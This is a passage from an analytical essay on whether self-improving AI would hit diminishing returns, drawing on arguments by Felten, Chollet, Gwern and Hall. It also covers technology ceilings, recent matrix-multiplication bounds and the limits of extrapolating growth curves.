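Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, which he illustrates with chess and Go. If the two grew in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years. He asks what measure of intelligence would both make that true and explain why such gains would bring godlike powers. If intelligence lags behind hardware, it can grow exponentially only if hardware grows faster than exponentially.

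### Logarithmic returns

In 2018, the computer scientist Edward Felten described a simple model of a machine that improves itself without an intelligence explosion, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, so over a time T its intelligence grows roughly as T log T, only slightly faster than linearly.

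For example, suppose a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. It starts at 100 units of intelligence and at first gains 10 units a year. By the time it reaches 10,000 units, the logarithm has doubled, from 2 to 4 in base 10, so the machine gains only 20 units a year, or 0.2 percent. Getting there takes about 560 years. If the rate had risen in proportion to intelligence itself, it would have taken less than 50.

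Felten's model shows that a machine could keep designing better machines without causing an explosion, so Good was wrong to say that one would "unquestionably" follow. Felten finds it plausible that real machine design works this way but says that nobody can know for sure. His main example is chess, where exponential growth in computing power and in the performance of algorithms has raised Elo ratings only linearly. The rise is linear partly because the Elo scale is logarithmic, as in Thorstad's chess example.

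Yudkowsky regards human evolution as evidence against models in which every linear gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. Human brains are larger than those of early hominids, but nowhere near a hundred times larger, so better brain design must account for much of the gain in intelligence.

### Arguments from computational complexity

Another version of the sceptical argument starts from hard problems in which a slight increase in size can require far more computing. Ramez Naam gives an example in which the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design only a machine √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 percent of the AI's own level.

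The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, answers that the AI could at least copy itself, producing a successor 100 percent as intelligent. Naam's figures make more sense if a fixed amount of computing produces a smaller gain each time. But an AI need not keep to a fixed amount of computing, and it may be able to get more as it becomes more capable.

Gwern also points out that results about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through nearly two million cities may be out of reach, but programs have found a route within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. Go is extremely hard in theory, yet machines now play it far better than people.

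Gwern's other main point is that small advantages can have large effects. A chess program that wins 94 percent of its games against the world champion would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches, ignoring draws. Humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, and Gwern thinks that each additional neuron probably brought less benefit than the last, but that the consequences were still enormous.

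Gwern thinks that taking an intelligence explosion seriously doesn't require believing that improvement will continue forever, only that it will end somewhere above the human level. This is a good answer to people who say AI could never change the world much. It helps Chalmers less, because a machine that wins nearly every match may still be far short of superintelligence as he defines it.

### Linear science

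In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that science advances at a roughly constant speed although the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Each discovery helps later researchers, but the next important one is harder to make. He cites physics, which he judges, without offering a measure, to have advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before.

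Chollet describes a simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, each with the same amount of effort available, and pick the best combination of discoveries still left. On average, the first researcher makes a contribution worth 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline, but these three figures don't quite fit that description, since the first drop is 61 percent and the second only 21 percent.

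He then models an AI that uses each discovery to work faster. Suppose its first discovery is worth 100 points and each later one is worth 80 percent of the one before. The total can never exceed 500 points. If the AI's speed is proportional to its point total, it can never work more than five times as fast as it did after its first discovery. It is close to that limit when it starts looking for its twentieth discovery, but that discovery is worth only 1.4 points and later ones are worth even less, so progress fades toward zero.

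Chollet's result follows from his assumption that each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor. It shows what would happen under steeply diminishing returns, but not that AI research has them. Chollet acknowledges that with enough big discoveries available, growth could look exponential at first, and that an infinite supply would change the result. He also challenges Kurzweil's view that new paradigms keep growth going, arguing that they face the same diminishing returns, but he again assumes a finite supply of discoveries.

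### Programs that ran out of steam

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) examines what some researchers call the "bootstrap fallacy", the supposed mistake of believing that a machine could improve itself without limit. They came to see this belief as a mistake because self-improvement had been on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI, yet half a century of attempts had produced no program that kept learning as people do. Some programs learned from experience, but only within a fixed area. Others were more general, but learned new things only when someone programmed them in.

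According to Hall, the programs that came closest to improving themselves were AM and Eurisko, by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM explored elementary mathematics for interesting concepts, and Eurisko could also revise the rules that guided its search. Both seemed to work well at first but then stalled. Hall thinks this happened because everything such a program builds gives it more possible things to try next, which makes useful additions harder to find. He saw the same limit in genetic programming, which develops programs by variation and selection.

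Hall nevertheless concludes that unlimited improvement is possible. Evolution also faces more possibilities with every structure it builds, yet it did not stop at single-celled life. Although individual scientists get set in their ways, science as a whole keeps replacing its ideas and has no obvious upper limit. He argues that if people can build a machine as capable as a human, they can build a community of such machines that works as science does. He thinks the members would have to be as able as research scientists, so he expects any takeoff to be slower than others have imagined. His argument from science assumes that discoveries do not run out, which Chollet denies.

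Yudkowsky explains the failures differently. He thinks a self-improving mind will nearly always get stuck if it is not intelligent enough to make significant improvements to itself, and take off if it is. On this view, AM and Eurisko would have been too far below the threshold for takeoff for their failures to be much evidence about a machine above it. But Yudkowsky calls the minimum conditions for takeoff a "great open uncertainty", and as long as nobody can say where the threshold is, any number of failed programs is consistent with his view.

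### What each side has to show

People who expect superintelligence need to show that returns can stay close to proportionate for long enough, not that improvement can continue forever. If each round of improvement brings a 10 percent gain, going from the human level to a hundred times that level takes 49 rounds. The rounds must also be short. At one round a month, 49 rounds take about four years, while at one a year they take nearly half a century.

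Sceptics have to show that returns fall early. Even if ideas get harder to find and physics sets a ceiling, a self-improving machine could first go far beyond human ability. If the first gain is 10 percent, each later gain would have to be smaller than the last by somewhere between 2 and 5 percent to keep the total below a hundredfold.

A few rounds of real self-improvement might not show whether the improvement has a limit. A system that starts at 100 and gains 10 percent each round reaches 161 after five rounds. If each gain is instead 5 percent smaller than the last (10 percent, then 9.5 percent, and so on), the system reaches 154 after five rounds but never gets much past 700.

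## Technologies that stopped improving and technologies that did not

The table shows what has happened to nine technologies, as one test of claim A, that people can improve any technology further. The figures are rounded. For prices, where lower is better, the ceiling would be a lowest possible price.

| Technology | Measure | Early value | Latest value | Ceiling | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
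| Large transformers | Share of power passed on | 95% (1890s) | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Error-correcting codes | Shannon's minimum energy as a share of the energy used | 11% (no code) | 99% (2001) | 100% | 99% |
| Combined-cycle power plants | Efficiency | 45% (about 1980) | 64% | 84% | 76% |
| Airliners | Cruising speed | 740 km/h (1952) | 900 km/h | 28,000 km/h | 3% |
| Solar modules | Price per watt | $100 (1976) | $0.10 (2025) | None known above zero | Unknown |
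| DNA sequencing | Cost per human genome | $95 million (2001) | $525 (2022) | None known above zero | Unknown |
| Lithium-ion batteries | Energy per kilogram | 80 Wh (1991) | 300 Wh | 3,500 Wh | 9% |
| Lighting | Lumens per watt | 0.1 (candle) | 210 (LED) | 350 | 60% |
| Electronic switches | Operations per joule | 0.03 (1945) | 1.4 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 0.3% |

### Close to a ceiling

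A transformer changes the voltage of an alternating current and loses a little energy as heat in its wires and iron core. Engineers have cut that loss from around 5 percent in the 1890s to around 0.2 percent today. They could keep halving it, but even a perfect transformer would deliver only about 0.2 percent more power than the best existing ones.

Error-correcting codes add check bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors caused by noise. For a code with one check bit per message bit, Shannon's theorem sets a minimum energy per message bit. Sending the message reliably without a code takes about nine times that much energy. The turbo codes that Claude Berrou and his colleagues presented in 1993 needed less than 20 percent more than the minimum. In 2001, Sae-Young Chung and colleagues simulated a code that needed only about 1 percent more.

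That code worked on blocks of ten million bits, and the receiver had to wait for a whole block before decoding it. A phone call sending 20,000 bits a second would take more than eight minutes to fill one. Engineers therefore still have work to do on codes with short blocks, although almost no further improvement is possible on the original measure.

A combined-cycle power plant burns gas in a turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. With gas at 1,600 °C and surroundings at room temperature, the Carnot limit is 84 percent, and the best plants reach about 64 percent. But the Carnot limit assumes that all the heat enters at the highest temperature. In a real plant, air enters the burner from the compressor at about 500 °C and is heated from there, which lowers the limit to roughly 75 percent. Hotter gas would raise the limit, but the gas is already hotter than the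 melting point of the turbine blades, which survive only because of ceramic coatings and a flow of cooling air.

### Stalled far below any ceiling

The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, cruised at about 740 kilometers an hour. By 1960 the Boeing 707 cruised at about 900, and a Boeing 787 flies at about the same speed today. Physics would have allowed faster airliners. The natural ceiling for travel between two places on Earth is about 28,000 kilometers an hour, the speed at which an aircraft would be moving fast enough to orbit the planet.

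Concorde carried passengers at more than twice the speed of other airliners from 1976 to 2003, crossing the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. It burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. It also made a sonic boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which ruled out many of the routes that might have made it profitable. Only British Airways and Air France bought it. Demand fell after a crash near Paris killed 113 people in 2000 and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001, while the small fleet became more expensive to maintain.

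Boeing ran into the same problem with a much smaller increase in speed. In 2001 it proposed the Sonic Cruiser, which would have flown just below the speed of sound. Airlines preferred to save fuel, so Boeing dropped the design the next year and developed the 787 instead. Manufacturers have cut the fuel that a new airliner burns per passenger by more than 40 percent since about 1970.

The history of airliners doesn't refute claim A, since engineers built a faster airliner and could build another. The American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025. But this history does show that people don't make every improvement they can. For nearly everyone who buys an airline ticket, arriving three hours earlier has not been worth the cost.

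### Still improving

Solar modules cost about a thousandth as much per watt as they did in 1976. The price has fallen by roughly 20 percent each time the total number ever made doubled. At that rate, another tenfold fall in price would require total production to grow about 1,300-fold, enough to cover around a tenth of the world's land with panels. Recent prices also make progress look faster than it has been, because Chinese manufacturers built too many factories and have been selling modules at a loss.

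Silicon solar cells are close to their limit on another measure, efficiency. The first practical silicon cell, made at Bell Labs in 1954, turned 6 percent of the energy in sunlight into electricity. The best silicon cells now convert almost 28 percent, and the limit for silicon is about 29.4 percent. Researchers have exceeded that limit by putting a layer of another material, perovskite, on top of the silicon, and these tandem cells have reached about 35 percent.

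DNA sequencing has improved unevenly. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $7 million in late 2007 to under $8,000 four years later, because laboratories switched to machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. It then fell more slowly, from about $1,200 in late 2015 to $525 in 2022. Manufacturers have since advertised genomes for $100 or less, but those prices generally cover only the chemicals.

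Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $108 in 2025, according to the research company BloombergNEF. Energy stored per kilogram has risen more slowly, nearly fourfold since Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991. The 3,500 watt-hours in the table is the energy released when lithium reacts with oxygen. Present designs have a much lower limit, so getting near 3,500 would require a different kind of battery.

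### Improved by replacing the design

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that a candle gives about 0.1 lumens of light per watt and that Edison's lamp of 1883 gave 2.6. Later bulbs with tungsten filaments reached about 15. A hotter filament gives more light for the same energy, but tungsten melts at 3,422 °C, and even at that temperature it would give only around 50 lumens per watt. LEDs have no hot filament, and the best LED bulbs on sale give about 210.

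So far, this fits the pattern Kurzweil describes, in which a new design takes over when an old one reaches its limit. But lighting itself also has a limit. White light that shows colors naturally contains at most about 350 lumens per watt, whatever produces it. Lighting has become about 2,000 times more efficient since the candle, but no future lamp can be even twice as efficient as the best LED bulbs.

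Electronic switches have much more room to improve. The ENIAC computer of 1945 had about 18,000 vacuum tubes, drew 150 kilowatts and did 5,000 additions a second, so each addition used 30 joules. NVIDIA's Rubin chips do more than 10 trillion times as much per joule, even allowing for their operations being simpler than ENIAC's ten-digit additions. They are still far below the efficiency ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimate for chips of this type, and a different design might exceed that ceiling.

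### How many algorithms have improved

These nine technologies are well-known examples, so they can't show how often improvement stops. Algorithms, the step-by-step methods that programs follow, allow a more systematic count. They are also the closest parallel to AI software, because a better algorithm gets more out of the same hardware.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers 113 families of algorithms, drawn from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. A family contains all the methods for solving one problem exactly, such as the 18 methods for sorting by comparison. Sherry and Thompson counted a new method as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier methods. The average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

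Just under half of the algorithm families showed little or no improvement, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. In those fast-improving families, the number of steps the first algorithm took typically grew exponentially with the size of the problem, and a later algorithm avoided this exponential growth. With 50 items, a method that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps needs about 10<sup>15</sup> of them, while one that takes n<sup>3</sup> needs 125,000.

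The rest of the results depend heavily on the size of the problem, because slower growth in the number of steps saves more on larger ones:

| Size of problem | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Hardware improved fairly smoothly, but algorithms improved in rare, large jumps. A long period without progress is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has reached a limit. Progress has slowed across the field, though. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families known at the time, and the share was lower in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms may already have been optimal, or that researchers may have found the easy improvements or turned to approximate methods, which they did not study. Most AI software is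 approximate, so these figures are only a rough guide to it.

Some of the families that did not improve may be at a ceiling, but not all are. Others may have received little attention, and some problems are still too hard to solve at these sizes. To tell which are at a ceiling, someone has to prove for each problem that no method could take fewer steps.

It is easy to prove that methods for solving the maximum subarray problem cannot be improved without limit. The problem is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. Adding up every possible run takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps for n numbers, and reusing earlier sums reduces that to about n<sup>2</sup>. The fastest method goes through the list once. At each number it keeps the best sum that ends there, either by extending the previous run or by starting a new one at that number. For the list −2, 3, −1, 4 those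 sums are −2, 3, 2 and 6, so the answer is 6. A blog post by the Computing Community Consortium (2024) puts the total gain at a trillion-fold for a million numbers. No method can skip a number, because that number might be large enough to change the answer. The steps must therefore grow at least in proportion to n, and those of the fastest method already grow no faster than that.

### Matrix multiplication

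A matrix is a grid of numbers, and AI systems do most of their computing by multiplying matrices. The textbook method for two n-by-n matrices uses n multiplications for each of the n<sup>2</sup> entries in the result, or n<sup>3</sup> in all. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be cut into four blocks and multiplied the same way, and the method can be repeated each time two blocks are multiplied. For matrices with 1,024 rows, ten rounds reduce the number of multiplications from 8<sup>10</sup>, about 1.07 billion, to 7<sup>10</sup>, about 282 million.

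The number of steps Strassen's method takes to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n<sup>2.81</sup>. Mathematicians compare later methods by this exponent, and ω (omega) is the lowest exponent that methods can get arbitrarily close to. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method that lowered the known upper limit on ω to 2.376.

The next 36 years of work on their approach lowered the upper bound on ω by only about 0.004. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026) reached 2.371177 with help from an AI system. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) lowered the bound by less than 0.00002 more. From these numbers alone, someone could reasonably have concluded that ω was about 2.37.

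By then, OpenAI had released two preprints that started from a different problem, the multiplication of polynomials. The first lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication below 2.258, and the second lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25. Together they reduced the exponent about 28 times as much as all previous work since 1990. The limit that the old approach had nearly reached was not a limit on matrix multiplication itself.

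The new approach also has a limit. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gives a version of the proof that describes an actual algorithm. It encodes several polynomial multiplications together so that c multiplications produce c + 2 results, although the encoded polynomials are slightly longer than the originals. For each value of c, repeating the procedure gives exponents as close as anyone likes to

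(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

With c = 10 the exponent is 2.367, already better than the old record. It falls to 2.261 with c = 100 and 2.251 with c = 1,000. A larger c always lowers the exponent, but never below 2.25. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proves that no combination of the ingredients it uses from OpenAI's proof can do better.

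The 9/4 result looks solid. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives another version of the proof, in addition to those from Pass and Amanov's group. But these are recent preprints, and *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) describes OpenAI's and the Amanov group's as not peer-reviewed.

### Has matrix multiplication reached its limit?

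On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released another preprint, which claims that no exact method can have an exponent below 9/4. If that is right, ω is exactly 9/4 and the exponent cannot be improved further. Before then, the best proven minimum was 2, because a method has to produce all n<sup>2</sup> entries of the result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the number 9/4 than by the prospect of proving any minimum above 2, according to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.

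The proof is by contradiction. It considers networks of simple components that check whether a list contains repeated items. If matrices could be multiplied with an exponent below 9/4, the same method could combine many of these networks into one smaller than the minimum size needed for the task. The exponent therefore cannot be below 9/4.

Kasanmascheff reports that OpenAI's proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, covers the exponent even for methods that use division. But the Russian report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) says it covers only methods without division. An outside audit confirmed the version without division.

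Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that the preprint also implies a result OpenAI had not announced. Checking a list of n items for repeats would need at least n(log n)<sup>a</sup> logic gates, for some positive a, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains. For general circuits, nobody had previously proved that a comparable problem needs more than a fixed multiple of n gates. Zamir found the paper confusing and badly written but told New Scientist he was sure this result was correct, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026). In early December it still had no formal review.

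In September the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun released a rival preprint arguing that ω is 2. He and OpenAI can't both be right, but if either is, the exponent has already reached its lowest possible value. If both are wrong, it can fall by at most another 0.25.

None of this will make computers faster soon, as NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* points out. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning that its number of steps includes an enormous constant factor. If that factor were 10<sup>20</sup>, the algorithm would beat the textbook method only for matrices with more than 10<sup>26</sup> rows. (Sherry and Thompson found that such large constants are unusual among the algorithms they could check.) The new minimum is also far below what the best known methods achieve for small matrices. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices must take at least 12 multiplications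 or divisions, while the best known method for complex numbers, found by AlphaEvolve, uses 48 multiplications.

### What nobody can improve

Claim A is false if a capability means performance on one stated measure. Several capabilities have provably reached their ceilings:

- No program can improve on the result that Schaeffer's checkers program guarantees.
- Strassen's method multiplies 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications, and Winograd proved in 1971 that six are not enough.
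- No method that compares pairs can always sort 12 items in fewer than 30 comparisons.
- The steps needed to find the maximum subarray cannot grow more slowly than the length of the list.

These examples rest on proofs, and a limit that experts only believe in would not count. Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by assuming that another problem is hard, and that assumption can be wrong. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) argues against one such assumption, about how long it takes to find certain tightly connected groups in a network.

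Defenders of claim A are right that each of these things could still be cheaper, smaller or faster. Schaeffer's program relied on a database of 39 trillion positions, and a later program might play just as well with much less memory. Pocket calculators added numbers correctly from the start, but their price has fallen from hundreds of dollars in the early 1970s to a few dollars now.

But the reply replaces the claim that people can always make checkers programs play better with the claim that people can always improve them in some way. The second claim may well be true of most products, and it matters to anyone who has to pay for them. It is also very hard to test, because when a critic proves that one measure cannot improve further, a defender can always point to another.

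The new measures have limits too. A program's response time cannot fall below zero, and a machine of a given size can store only a finite amount of data. Cost may not keep falling once performance has stopped improving, either. Large electrical transformers have become much more expensive in the United States since 2019 because demand has grown faster than factories' capacity to make them.

The argument about AI depends on whether a gain on the new measure, such as speed, brings a gain on the old one, such as playing strength. A faster Go program usually plays better because it can examine more moves in the time allowed, but a faster version of Schaeffer's checkers program could still guarantee only a draw.

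## Whether a growth curve can show that a limit is near

Researchers have proved where the limit is for checkers and for sorting. Most capabilities have no such proof, so people look at a graph of past progress and ask whether it has begun to flatten. That rarely helps, because a technology far below its limit grows almost exactly as it would without one.

### A logistic curve before it bends

Suppose a technology would double every two years if nothing held it back, but instead follows a logistic curve, starting at 1 percent of its ceiling. It reaches 10 percent after about seven years, when its growth rate is still only a tenth lower than it would be without a ceiling. It reaches 50 percent after about thirteen years, when its growth rate is half what it would be without a ceiling, and 90 percent about six years later.

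These times can be calculated from the ratio of the part achieved to the part remaining, which on a logistic curve keeps doubling at the unrestrained rate. The ratio is 1/99 at the start, 1/9 at 10 percent and 1 at the halfway point. Reaching 10 percent therefore takes an 11-fold rise, or about 3.5 doublings, and reaching the halfway point takes a 99-fold rise, or about 6.6 doublings.

The table follows three technologies that start at level 1 with the same unrestrained doubling time of two years.

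| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 12 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

After four years the three levels are within 3 percent of each other. Absolute yearly gains are even more misleading than levels, because a technology on a logistic curve gains the most per year when it is halfway to its ceiling.

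An observer could in principle calculate the ceiling of a logistic curve from its early slowdown, but a small measurement error would change the estimate a lot. Suppose growth at level 10 is 10 percent below the unrestrained rate, which implies a ceiling of 100. An observer who measured the slowdown as 5 percent would put the ceiling at 200, one who measured it as 15 percent would put it at 67, and one who found no slowdown would conclude that there was no ceiling. Early data also can't confirm that the curve is logistic.

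### Infinity in November 2026

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population, going back to the time of Christ. A hyperbolic curve fitted the estimates with a typical error of about 7 percent. On this curve, the population is roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, when it becomes infinite. They gave the date as Friday, November 13, 2026, though Yakovenko notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) that the exact day was a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

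*A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) points out that they did not expect an infinite number of people either. They were describing what would happen if the old pattern continued, and they wanted governments to bring birth rates down. They explained the pattern by suggesting that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population might be better at overcoming limits on its growth. Arguments for an intelligence explosion rely on a similar feedback loop.

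The curve was fairly accurate for about three decades. It predicted a population of about 4.6 billion for 1987, when the real figure was about 5 billion, and that year Umpleby published an article in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But growth had already slowed to about 1.8 percent a year, while the formula by then required about 2.5 percent. The population was still ahead only because it had grown faster than the formula predicted in earlier years.

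Population fell behind the curve around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). For the middle of 2023, the formula gave more than 50 billion people, but the actual population was 8.06 billion. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains that population had grown because medicine, sanitation and better food supplies kept more children alive, not because families were having more children. As child deaths fell, parents chose to have fewer children.

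Von Foerster and his colleagues trusted their date partly because it seemed to become more precise over time. They calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. So a forecast can converge on a date for a thousand years and still be wrong about what will happen then. The formula also failed for the distant past, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

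Better data have not removed the problem. Yakovenko finds that a hyperbola still fits the population from 1700 to 2000, and that it now reaches infinity in 2030. Because the figures since 2000 have fallen below that curve, he modifies it to peak at 8.2 billion people in 2030. The United Nations, which forecasts births and deaths instead of extending a curve, expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

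*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes an even older forecast of this type. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal production kept doubling and extended the pattern to technology and human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### Limits announced too early

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In the early 1980s many engineers expected that light would never print features much smaller than a micrometer. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in *Science* that several obstacles to smaller transistors had no known solution. A typical new processor then had between 10 and 30 million transistors, and by 2022 some had more than 100 billion. That year Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, declared Moore's law dead. Thorstad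 reports that many forecasters expect it to end this decade and most others think it already has.

Some of these warnings were right about a different measure. Processor clock speeds, for example, stopped rising much in the mid-2000s, while the number of transistors kept growing. A run of false alarms also does not show that there is no limit, because a chip of a given size can hold only a finite number of transistors.

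Fitting an S-curve doesn't reliably prevent this mistake. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a prominent advocate of S-curves in forecasting, fitted one to the spread of the internet and concluded that use would level off at about 72 percent. According to Fisher and Severini, about 92 percent of Americans now use it, and the share is still rising. Modis had presented his figure as a rough illustration and acknowledged that later data could change it. Even so, this should have been an easy case, because a share of the population can't exceed 100 percent.

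### What statistical forecasts can do

Researchers have tested simple forecasts on many technologies at once, usually by hindcasting. They choose a past year, make a forecast using only the data available by then, and compare it with what happened.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well six proposed laws forecast the costs of 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. One law fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. The other five performed about equally well. They included a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles.

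Errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. Nagy and his co-authors measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between the forecast and actual cost, and found that the square root of the error rose by about 0.025 with each additional year of the forecast. For example, using data up to 2009, they expected electricity from home solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, give or take a factor of two, and 2 cents in 2030, give or take a factor of about five.

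Moore's and Wright's laws predicted costs almost equally well because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially. If production doubles every three years, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling also falls by that percentage every three years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast is wrong, the other's is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

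The two laws would disagree if production stopped growing. Suppose factories have been doubling their cumulative output every three years and then hold their yearly production constant. The next three doublings would take about four, nine and seventeen years. Costs would fall more and more slowly under Wright's law, but at the same rate as before under Moore's. Nagy and colleagues had too few examples of this to tell which law would be right, so their data can't show whether progress would continue at the same rate after rapid growth in production ended.

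Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, looking up to 20 years ahead. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady trend, so that each year's cost moves by the trend plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In the simplest version of their model, the average squared error is proportional to

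τ + τ<sup>2</sup>/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the accumulated shocks. The second comes from misjudging the trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With five yearly changes, the expression is 1.2 for a one-year forecast, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root, so it is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one. With 16 yearly changes, the twenty-year value falls from 100 to 45.

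Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, actual progress was slightly slower than forecast, although few of their data series were long enough to test this. Either a ceiling or increasingly difficult research would produce some slowing, but this evidence is too limited to establish that progress slowed.

Solar module prices since 2013 can be used to check Farmer and Lafond's method. In 2013 a module cost $0.82 per watt, and the price had been falling by about 10 percent a year. Farmer and Lafond gave a probability of about 5 percent that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. Their formula implies a middle forecast of about $0.25 for 2025, with a 95 percent range from about $0.05 to $1.27. The actual price was about $0.10, or roughly $0.07 in 2013 dollars. That is within the range, but the range is very wide, with a top about 26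 times its bottom.

Their results also show how hard it would be to notice a ceiling. They found that technologies that improve faster also fluctuate more. Their fitted relationship implies that a technology whose cost halves every two years departs from its trend by about 28 percent in a typical year. If the technology with a ceiling of 100 in the earlier table fluctuated that much, random shocks would typically have moved it by a factor of 2.7 after 12 years, while the ceiling would have lowered it by a factor of only 1.6. The ceiling's effect would not exceed a typical random deviation until about year 16, when the technology would already be at 72 percent of its ceiling.

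### The technologies missing from the data

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant decline. Those 13 included crude oil, gasoline, corn, refined sugar and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Removing them was reasonable, because Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how well one can forecast improving technologies. But it would be circular to cite the other 53 as evidence that technologies improve.

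Even the original 66 are not a random sample. Researchers chose them mainly because data were available, and people tend to record the prices of products that sell. Nagy and his co-authors required at least ten consecutive years of both cost and production figures, which excludes anything that manufacturers soon abandoned. Much of the data on chemicals comes from a book published in 1972, so it leaves out what happened to those products later.

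Suppose there are 1,000 technologies, each with a 10 percent chance every year of permanently ceasing to improve, and nobody keeps records of the ones that have stopped. After ten years about 350 are still improving, and a database that requires ten years of figures will contain only those 350. Every technology in it will have improved every year, yet about two thirds of them will stop within the next decade.

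Surveys of experts can have a similar problem. Bostrom used surveys of AI researchers to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' creators had run. People who already take human-level AI seriously are also more likely to answer questions about it.

### What a perfect record proves

Suppose, despite these problems, that someone has a complete and accurate record of 100 attempts to improve a technology, all successful. Laplace's rule, which earlier gave a 5 in 6 chance for the next computing paradigm, now gives a 101/102 chance, or about 99 percent, that the next attempt succeeds. More generally, after n successes in n attempts, the chance that the next m all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). That chance is about 50 percent for the next 100 attempts, about 9 percent for the next 1,000,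 and zero for an endless run.

Anyone who uses Laplace's rule has ruled out endless success before looking at the record. The rule starts by treating every chance of success between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely. There are infinitely many such values, so each one, including exactly 100 percent, gets a probability of zero.

Another person might begin with a 50 percent probability that improvement never fails, and use Laplace's assumption for the other 50 percent. A run of 100 successes is certain if improvement never fails, but has a probability of only 1 in 101 on Laplace's assumption. The record therefore multiplies the odds that improvement never fails by 101, which raises the probability from 50 to 99 percent. The table gives the results for other starting probabilities.

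| Initial probability that improvement never fails | After 100 successes | Chance that the next 1,000 all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 55% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 93% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99% |

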